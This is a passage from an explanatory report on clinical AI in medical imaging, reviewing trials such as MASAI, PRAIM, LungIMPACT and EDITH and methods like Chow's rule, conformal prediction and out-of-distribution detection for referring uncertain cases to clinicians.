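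Hospitals must volunteer for a trial, and they need decent equipment and staff who can collect data. The hospitals where software is most likely to perform poorly therefore seldom take part. A trial that recruits for a year or two may also end before a hospital replaces its scanners.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the commercial program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

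*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. For 100 women, that means roughly 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a measured reduction of 44.2%. It also reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). False positives did not increase significantly. Some accounts give lower figures because they use an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives interim rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

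Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it spares women harm later. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screens. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

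This result shows non-inferiority but does not prove a reduction. Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to call the new method non-inferior if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just inside that limit. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The claim that the program cut interval cancers by 12% omits this uncertainty.

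Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, at the same specificity of 98.5%. This difference is statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of cancers:

| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
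| Sensitivity | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/355 = 73.8% |

The radiologists who used the program found 76 more cancers at screening, but their patients had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with the program would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, regardless of what would have happened if they had gone undetected. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65 extra cancers. The rest would have been found later, probably at the next screen, or would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis.

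A panel of cancer specialists, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. The group with the program also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, such as larger tumours (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with the program and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

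MASAI is much better evidence than anything available for the older computer-aided detection in American mammography. In the trial, a deep-learning program helped radiologists in a working screening service. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of marking them, and it tested only one version of one program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). A service that copies the Swedish method with the newer version would send a somewhat different set of women to a second reader.

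### The German PRAIM study

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) say that earlier prospective studies, including MASAI, covered too few sites, equipment makers and radiologists to represent everyday screening. Their own study, PRAIM, was more varied, with 463,094 women, 119 radiologists, 12 German sites and machines from five manufacturers. The software came from the Berlin company Vara, which employed some of the authors.

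Vara's program tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. It did not classify the rest. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the program showed an alert and marked an area for the radiologist to look at again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The adjusted cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with the program than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 compared with 5.7 per 1,000 women. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the program and 38.3 without it.

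The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to report it in Vara's viewer or their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked features that help with suspicious cases. As a result, women with cancer were overrepresented in the comparison group.

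An invented example shows how this misleads. Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 1,000 tagged examinations, none of which shows cancer, and 1,000 untagged ones, of which 15 do. They use the program for 800 of the tagged examinations and 400 of the untagged ones, and it doesn't change what they find. The AI group then has 6 cancers in 1,200 examinations, or 5 per 1,000, and the comparison group has 9 in 800, or about 11 per 1,000, so the program looks harmful.

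Eisemann and colleagues first estimated each examination's propensity score, which is the probability that it would be in the AI group, given who read it and whether it had the tag. In the example, the score is 0.8 for tagged examinations and 0.4 for untagged ones. The researchers then weighted each examination by the probability that it would have been in the other group. The tagged examinations in the AI group therefore count as 800 × 0.2 = 160 and the untagged ones as 400 × 0.6 = 240. In the comparison group, the totals are 200 × 0.8 = 160 and 600 × 0.4 = 240. Both groups now have the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations, and both have 9 cancers per 1,000.

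Much of PRAIM's result depends on this adjustment. Without it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%. The recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and fell slightly below the other group's only after adjustment. That reversal is plausible if the radiologists who recall many women also used the program more often. Other methods of adjustment gave similar results. The researchers also ran a check in which the program should have had no effect, and the estimated effect was 0.8%. They concluded that no bias remained, but the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a fairly large bias.

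It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. The rate of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never spread, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that chance could explain. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers. They say two to three years of follow-up should help show how much of the increase is overdiagnosis.

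The researchers also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate 15% lower. Of the 2,881 cancers in the whole study, radiologists had found 45 among the tagged examinations, counting both groups. The estimate includes only cancers found at screening. Cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed will appear only in the follow-up.

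### Other designs in breast screening

In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists and a program read the same women's mammograms. The program plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the program alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software support and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with MASAI and reports a ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55), but advises readers not to use the figure because the studies addressed different questions. A program that replaces a reader could succeed by finding as many cancers as before, while one that assists a lone reader should find more.

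### A null result for chest X-rays

A program can read images accurately without benefiting patients. The LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. The trial randomised the days on which the program, qXR, alerted staff to X-rays it classified as abnormal. Staff could see qXR's findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of prioritisation.

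| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ either. The result for CT scans is fairly precise, since the confidence interval excludes an average time saving of more than 7%. For cancer diagnosis, the interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

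This is probably because reporting was never the main delay. Saving 13 hours makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for a scan, and only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. Software that only reorders the reporting list does not free up scanner appointments. In a smaller trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), specially trained radiographers reported the X-rays straight away and could send patients directly for a scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

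In LungIMPACT, the program and the human reports disagreed on 30.3% of the X-rays. According to the abstract, expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of these cases, but that number appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. The paper's breakdown adds up to 4,994 cases out of 26,505 reviewed, or 19%. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had X-rays that the program had marked as abnormal and the human reporter had called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were classed as abnormal by both. The program's marks were on the screen in those 53 cases, so showing an accurate alert does not ensure that anyone acts on it.

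### Eye screening in Rwanda and Tanzania

Faster results have helped patients in places where waits are usually long and many people never return. In Rwanda, the eye charity Orbis enrolled 827 people at four diabetes clinics in the RAIDERS trial. Healio's *AI improves diabetic retinopathy followup in underserved regions* (2023) reports that attendance at follow-up was more than 30% higher with AI than with off-site reading by a specialist. The randomised comparison included only people whose photographs the program had judged to need a referral. Half learned this at once, and the others heard after a human had graded their photographs three to five days later. Because the comparison excluded patients whose disease the program missed, the trial measured the benefit of faster results but not the program's accuracy.

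A larger trial in Tanzania covered 2,378 people in screening programmes at 24 hospitals. Among people with diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer, 35.9% of those who had AI-supported screening attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those who had the usual service, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. The AI-supported group also attended sooner, after 10.9 days on average instead of 36.9. Under the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence supported diabetic retinopathy screening*, the comparison includes only people who truly had referable disease, so healthy people whom the AI referred by mistake cannot have inflated the result.

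The two groups differed in more than the use of AI. Patients in the AI group received their result and spoke to a health worker face to face on the same day, while those in the usual service were telephoned weeks later. A trained person grading photographs on the spot might have done as well, but these programmes are short of such people. Even with AI, almost two-thirds of those who needed specialist care did not attend within eight weeks. Neither trial followed patients long enough to show whether fewer of them lost their sight.

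These trials also suggest that software may be worth using in a clinic even if it is less accurate than a specialist, provided more patients attend follow-up. Suppose a specialist's reading catches 95% of disease and 18% of those patients attend follow-up, while a program catches 85% and 36% attend. Of 1,000 patients with disease, 171 reach a clinic in the first case and 306 in the second. The program helps more people, although the 150 it wrongly reassured may be worse off than if nobody had screened them.

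Randomised trials have also tested colonoscopy software that marks possible growths on live video while the doctor moves the camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* ranks the evidence of benefit for colonoscopy and breast screening as the strongest for tasks of this kind. A trial that compares procedures with and without the software cannot show whether doctors who rely on it lose skill.

### The EDITH trial

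In November 2026, Cambridge began recruiting for a British trial much larger than MASAI. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* gives the size as nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000.

The trial will randomly assign each clinic day at each centre to one of three methods. On some days, two people will read every mammogram, as they do now. On others, one person will read it and the program will act as second reader. On the rest, the program will read first, and its score will determine whether one or two people read the mammogram. Cases with a very high score will always go to arbitration, where further experts decide. At least one person will look at every mammogram. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one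 of the trial's leaders, says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that the team has tested four AI systems for accuracy and will use them in the trial.

The researchers will count a method as clinically better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. Mammograms that the program cannot read, for example because of breast implants, will go to two human readers but stay in the analysis of their assigned group. The results will therefore reflect the effect of images the program cannot read, which were the main problem in the Thai eye clinics.

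EDITH could answer several questions about unfamiliar images that MASAI left open. The researchers will randomly assign one program to each centre. Near the end of the trial, they will run the participating companies' programs on stored mammograms from it to find out which works best with each manufacturer's machines. A hospital would have needed this information before running Mia on the Grampian machines. The researchers also plan to compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and income group, and to develop a method for monitoring the software after a national rollout.

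Randomising by day also helps to reveal errors caused by equipment changes. If an upgrade to a mammography machine raises a program's scores, recalls should jump on the days with AI and stay level on the days without it at the same centre. A before-and-after study could mistake such a jump for a change in the women attending. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a set-up phase in which two people read every mammogram as usual while the team checks the program at that centre. This will give some protection against gross errors at the start, but it also makes the trial less informative about hospitals that skip the check.

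The answer on interval cancers will take longer. British women have a mammogram every three years, and the final analysis will wait until they have had another screen or more than three years of follow-up. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so that analysis cannot be complete before late 2031. With 220,000 women per group and the Swedish cancer rates, a ratio of 0.88 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.02, instead of 0.65 to 1.18. Because British women go longer between screens, there should be more interval cancers, which would narrow the confidence interval further. But a real reduction of 12% could still be hard to prove, even in the largest trial of its kind.

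### What success in screening implies for each view

Breast screening suits software unusually well because staff take the same standard views of every woman, the program looks for one disease, and developers can train on millions of images with known outcomes. The intrinsic-limit view predicts failure on images far from the training data. Most screening mammograms are close to that data, so all the results from MASAI and PRAIM are consistent with the intrinsic-limit view.

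The trials do refute the cruder claim that software which learns by association cannot be useful outside the laboratory. PRAIM goes further and supports the engineering-gap view, at least for changes of equipment, because its machines came from five manufacturers and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study. But Vara had set the program's thresholds on German screening data and monitored it throughout. The published subgroups also divide women by age, breast density and screening round, not by machine, so the program could have done badly on one manufacturer's images and still produced a good overall result.

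The human readers in MASAI also protected patients from some kinds of failure. If a new scanner raised every AI score, radiologists would read more mammograms twice and no woman would lose a reader. If it lowered the scores, some women with cancer would have one reader instead of two. The same drop would be far more dangerous in a service where nobody read low-scoring mammograms. MASAI's success is therefore good evidence for delegating part of the second reading to AI, but much weaker evidence for delegating the first.

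Rare cases are the hardest to test, even in a very large trial. MASAI's AI group had about 420 cancers, so missing a few of an unfamiliar kind would barely have changed its average. Tests at other hospitals have the same problem. The 45 cancers that radiologists found among PRAIM's "normal" examinations may be more informative than its average. If many of them were unusual types of cancer, that would support the intrinsic-limit view. If most were ordinary cancers that were small or faint, better training or a lower threshold might catch them.

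## Tests of whether a model can recognise cases it should not judge

A hospital could safely use a model that fails on some images if software could pick out those images and send them to a clinician. Without knowing the correct diagnosis, the software would need to give each image a score that separates likely errors from likely correct answers. Researchers have proposed many such scores, but they usually test them on images like the training data, where errors are easier to detect.

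### Confidence and the cost of a referral

The simplest test uses the model's own confidence. A network that chooses between diagnoses first computes a raw score for each. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so the final values add up to 1. Raw scores of 2 for "ill" and 0 for "healthy" become 0.88 and 0.12, and the confidence is the larger number, 88%.

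Chow's rule, which takes its name from a researcher who worked on character-reading machines in the 1950s, sets the confidence a model needs before a hospital accepts its answer. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost *d*. If the top probability is *p*, accepting the answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and referring the case costs *d*. Accepting is at least as cheap when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, which means

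*p* ≥ 1 − *d*

A hospital that considers one error as bad as ten referrals would set *d* at 0.1 and accept answers with at least 90% confidence. The table applies this threshold to 1,000 images classified by a model whose probabilities are accurate.

| Confidence | Images | Cost if the model decides | Cost if clinicians decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 14 | 70 |
| 85% | 200 | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 10 |

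Under the rule, the model decides 700 cases and clinicians decide 300, for a total loss of 14 + 20 + 10 = 44. The total would be 84 if the model decided every case and 100 if every case were referred.

In medicine, a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm, so the same reasoning gives two thresholds. If the penalty is 1 for a miss, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.05 for a referral, the model should clear patients whose probability of disease is at most 5%, report disease when it is at least 75%, and refer everyone in between.

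Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a model is 97% confident in its answer on each of 100 images from a new scanner, but only 60 of the answers are right. The rule accepts all 100, so the hospital gets 40 errors when it expected 3. Referring all 100 patients would have been only as bad as 10 errors.

A network can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the instrument visible in video frames of gallbladder surgery. When it answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had never been trained on. A 90% threshold would therefore tend to accept the unfamiliar frames and refer the familiar ones. The network's internal representations of most of the robotic instruments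 were close to those of graspers. Softmax cannot express "none of these" because its probabilities must add up to 1 even when no answer is right.

### Recalibrating confidence

Developers often correct overconfidence or underconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. They choose *T* using labelled images. A value above 1 lowers confidence, and a value below 1 raises it.

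Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether such a correction still works at another hospital. They trained two networks to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs on X-rays from Stanford, chose *T* using 202 other Stanford X-rays, and applied it to X-rays from a different hospital system. Both networks had been underconfident on the 202 X-rays, so every *T* was below 1. On the X-rays from the other hospital system, the correction barely changed calibration error but raised average confidence in wrong answers for both networks and both conditions. One network's average confidence in its wrong answers about fluid rose from 72% to 76%.

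The rise is consistent because a *T* below 1 moves every probability away from 50%, so confidence in wrong answers has to rise along with confidence in right ones. This matters to a hospital with a fixed threshold. With the *T* chosen for that network, 0.746, a confidence of 85% becomes 91%, so an answer that Chow's rule would have referred at a 90% threshold now passes. The estimates of *T* are also uncertain, because only about seven of the 202 films showed a collapsed lung.

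Calibration is also different from the ability to detect errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two hypothetical models that give identical answers. One model's confidence equals its chance of being right. The other ranks the cases in the same order, but its confidence is always between 90% and 100%. Because the ranking is the same, both models have an AUC of 0.82 for separating right answers from wrong ones. A hospital could use either model if it chose its confidence threshold from past results, but if it applied Chow's rule with a 90% threshold, it would accept every answer from the overconfident model.

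### Distance and disagreement

A detector can also measure how far an image is from the training data. Before its final step, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features. Developers run the training images through the trained network and calculate the average and spread of the features for each diagnosis. They then measure the distance from a new image's features to the nearest average, set a limit that most familiar images fall within, and refer any image beyond it.

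A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the training average in units of their spread. If a feature averages 10 in the training images with a standard deviation of 2, a new image with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The distance also accounts for features that vary together. If two features usually rise and fall together, an image with a high value for one and a low value for the other is far from the average, even if each value is common by itself.

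This method can fail because training selects features that help with the original task. A disease that leaves those features unchanged will seem close to the training data, however strange it looks to a radiologist.

Another approach is to train several networks that differ only in their random seeds and look for disagreement between their predictions. If five networks put the probability of disease at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.10, the average is 0.62, and the hospital refers the case. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, uses one network and repeats the prediction with different parts of it randomly switched off.

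Underspecification makes disagreement between copies of a model useful. Copies of the network for diabetic eye disease behaved alike on images from familiar cameras and differently on images from a new one, so their disagreement could have served as a warning. But if every copy learns to associate a portable X-ray machine's marker with pneumonia, all of them will confidently misread a healthy patient's film with that marker.

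### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The hospital first collects labelled calibration cases that were not used in training. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means a poor prediction. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *n* cases and a permitted error rate of α, the limit for including a diagnosis in the set is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, that is the 90th lowest score.

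For a new patient, the hospital keeps every diagnosis whose score would be within the limit. If the limit is 0.7, it keeps each diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A film with probabilities of 90% for "ill" and 10% for "healthy" gets the single answer "ill". A film with 60% and 40% gets both answers, and the hospital refers the patient.

The set will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, provided that new patients come from the same source as the calibration set. If the score for a new patient's correct diagnosis is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the correct diagnosis within the limit. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but such a model produces a high limit and many double answers.

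The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold while the method fails badly for some of them. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, prediction sets that contain the right answer for all 900 healthy patients and none of the ill ones still reach 90% coverage. Calibrating separately on ill and healthy patients solves this, but the hospital then needs at least 19 ill patients for a 95% target, and many more for a stable limit.

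The average also includes cases that the model leaves undecided. Suppose the model gives both possible answers for 800 of 1,000 patients, so those sets always include the right one. It gives a single answer for the other 200, and 100 of those answers are wrong. The sets include the right answer for 90% of all patients, but half of the single answers are wrong. Anyone who plans to delegate the single-answer cases to the model should measure the error rate on those cases directly.

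A distribution shift removes the guarantee. Suppose the calibration set has 800 sharp images, 5% of which score above the limit, and 200 blurred ones, 30% of which do. That is 100 failures in 1,000 images, the intended rate of 10%. At a clinic where half of the images are blurred, the failure rate rises to 17.5%.

If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration cases. Sharp images have fallen from 80% of images to 50%, so each counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a case. Blurred images have risen from 20% to 50%, so each counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 cases. The hospital then raises the limit until only 10% of the total weight lies above it. It can estimate these weights from the new clinic's images without needing their diagnoses.

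Weighting works only if patients whose images look the same are equally likely to have disease at both places. Unlabelled images are not always enough to check this, by the impossibility argument. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of image missing from the calibration set, because there are no such cases to give more weight.

### Finding wrong answers

Detecting an odd image is a different task from detecting a wrong answer. A model may correctly read a film with an unfamiliar style of marker, and referring that film wastes a clinician's time. The model may also miss a collapsed lung on an ordinary-looking film because there is no chest drain, and a detector of odd images would probably not refer that film.

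Bernhardt and colleagues tested how well nine confidence scores identified wrong answers on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, mostly with test images from the same source as the training images. They included scores based on feature distance, Monte Carlo dropout and groups of networks. None consistently did better than plain softmax confidence. Groups of networks made fewer errors than single networks, but were not reliably better at identifying the errors they did make.

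The scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, with an AUC above 0.75 on every dataset. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold to refer 20% of correct answers to clinicians, a very high share of errors still escaped referral on most datasets. Clinicians would have had much extra work, and many wrong answers would still have reached patients.

### Finding unfamiliar images

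A detector of unfamiliar images usually has to learn from familiar images alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can do this in every situation. They call detection learnable if a method's error approaches the lowest its class of models can achieve as the training data grow, regardless of what the unfamiliar images look like or how common they are.

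Detection fails this standard when familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 10% of familiar films and on every film of a new disease. If 1% of patients have the new disease, flagging every film with the shadow as unfamiliar is wrong for 9.9% of patients, while ignoring the shadow is wrong for 1%. If half of patients have the disease, the error rates are 5% and 50%. The best rule therefore depends on how common the disease is, which the model can't learn from the training films.

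Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible 320 × 320 greyscale films has almost 250,000 digits, so the result offers little reassurance in practice. Detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

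*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later proved similar limits for detectors judged by AUC, so the problem is not just where to put the threshold. But *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several cases that were impossible under the original standard are possible under a weaker one, which roughly allows the amount of data required to vary from one problem to another.

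Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors of unfamiliar images on 14 datasets, using networks trained to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in surgical video, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The table shows results for the difficult cases, which are unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, such as other tumours, other operations, or brains with strokes. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

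| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Feature distance combined with raw scores (ViM) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance, features from all stages | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Softmax confidence was hardly better than chance on these unfamiliar images, although Bernhardt and colleagues had found nothing consistently better for detecting errors on familiar ones. A hospital may therefore need to use softmax confidence to catch errors on familiar images and feature distance to detect unfamiliar images. Results from everyday photographs are a poor guide to choosing a detector for medical images, because methods based on the network's output probabilities tended to do better on photographs.

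The average of 0.96 in the last row is misleading, as Gutbrod and colleagues warn. That detector uses features from the network's early stages, which respond to edges and colours, and the researchers tuned it on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It separated unfamiliar tissue from familiar tissue almost perfectly when the scanner, laboratory and species had all changed, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and laboratory, so it was apparently detecting the change of equipment more than the change of disease.

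The intrinsic-limit view predicts roughly that pattern, since the detectors did best when an image looked different and worst when mainly its medical content had changed. However, developers can prepare for failures they can foresee. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, built a detector for software that outlines lung tumours on CT. They trained it on features from the outlined regions in scans of lung cancer and scans of other conditions. As few as 20 scans of each kind were enough for good results.

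When its training included examples of the relevant condition, the detector reached an AUC above 0.93 for other chest diseases, such as blood clots in the lungs, and above 0.99 for scans of the abdomen. It also reached 0.94 on two datasets it had not trained on, one of patients with COVID-19 and one of patients with breast cancer. The COVID-19 dataset was probably the easier of the two, because the training examples included chest scans from people who had tested negative for COVID-19. The experiment supports the engineering-gap view for predictable mistakes, such as sending an abdominal scan to lung software, but it is weaker evidence about diseases that nobody anticipated.

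False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 10,000 images, it flags 8 of the 10 unfamiliar ones and about 500 familiar ones. If a flag only means that a radiologist reads the image as usual, the hospital saves about 5% less work than it hoped, which may be acceptable. The two unfamiliar images it misses are the greater danger if nobody else reads them.

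### Heatmaps as warnings

Many products show a heatmap beside the result, meant to help readers notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can identify individual errors. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and examined 303,768 decisions by each, on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest.

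For one of the networks, this heatmap measure separated correct from false positive findings with an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. Confidence, measured as distance from the operating threshold, gave 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. The researchers then combined the two measures, using NIH films to set the weights. Their results rule out an improvement in AUC of more than 0.011 at any site for either network.

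In Hanoi, adding the heatmap measure made error detection worse for that network. Findings with more concentrated heatmaps had been slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH, so the combined detector treated concentration as a warning sign, but in Hanoi such findings were more likely to be correct. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings at the two places. NIH labels are also unreliable, so some findings counted as errors there may have been correct.

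The failure makes sense because a false positive also requires strong evidence somewhere in the image, usually in the chest. For one of the two network types, the complete heatmap is the final score spread over the image, so it is not an independent check on that score.

Confidence was only modestly useful at the new hospitals. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, still far too many to accept without review. Confidence was better at separating missed findings from correct negatives, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.84.

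### Dividing cases between program and clinician

A program can be less accurate than radiologists overall and still improve a service if it decides only the cases it handles well. Christian Leibig and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Vara's software, which they developed and evaluated on nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. In their method, decision referral, the program clears examinations that are very likely to be normal and leaves the rest to radiologists, who can consult it. Ridley gives the results in *Radiologists and AI*.

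| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

In testing, decision referral would have found 26 more of every 1,000 cancers than the average radiologist and recalled 10 fewer of every 1,000 healthy women. The program could have cleared 63% of examinations at two sites reserved for external testing.

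The study shows that a program and radiologists can have complementary strengths on ordinary screening images. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar images, because even the external sites belonged to the same national programme. The test counted only cancers found at screening. The researchers used past examinations, so they could not observe how radiologists would behave if most normal examinations were removed from their worklists. PRAIM later tested Vara's software in live screening, but radiologists still read the examinations that the software tagged as normal.

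CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023, learns from past cases when to refer a case to a clinician. It uses the model's scores, clinicians' opinions and confirmed diagnoses to estimate whether the model or clinicians are more reliable at each score. For example, if the model was right 99.5% of the time on very low scores and clinicians were right 99% of the time, the model should judge those cases. If the model was right 60% of the time on middling scores and clinicians 85%, clinicians should judge them. The scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities, but their meaning must stay the same. After an upgrade like the one in Grampian, CoDoC could send the wrong patients to clinicians until someone recalculated which scores to refer.

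### Unequal benefits from referral

Referral can raise average accuracy while making decisions worse for some patients. Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that accepting only a model's more confident answers can widen differences in accuracy between groups. The danger is greatest when a model relies on a shortcut that fails for one group, because its errors there may be among its most confident answers.

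For example, suppose a model reads films of 900 patients who have had a chest drain or have healthy lungs, and gets 810 right. It also reads films of 100 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, and gets 60 right. The hospital refers all low-confidence cases.

| | Accuracy before referral | Cases referred | Errors among the rest | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 90% | 150 | 10 of 750 | 98.7% |
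| Untreated collapsed lung | 60% | 30 | 35 of 70 | 50% |
| Everyone | 87% | 180 | 45 of 820 | 94.5% |

Average accuracy improves by more than seven points, but the model is now wrong for half of the patients with an untreated collapsed lung whose films it still decides. Its correct answers for patients with this condition often had low confidence, so the hospital referred many of those cases, while most of its wrong answers had high confidence.

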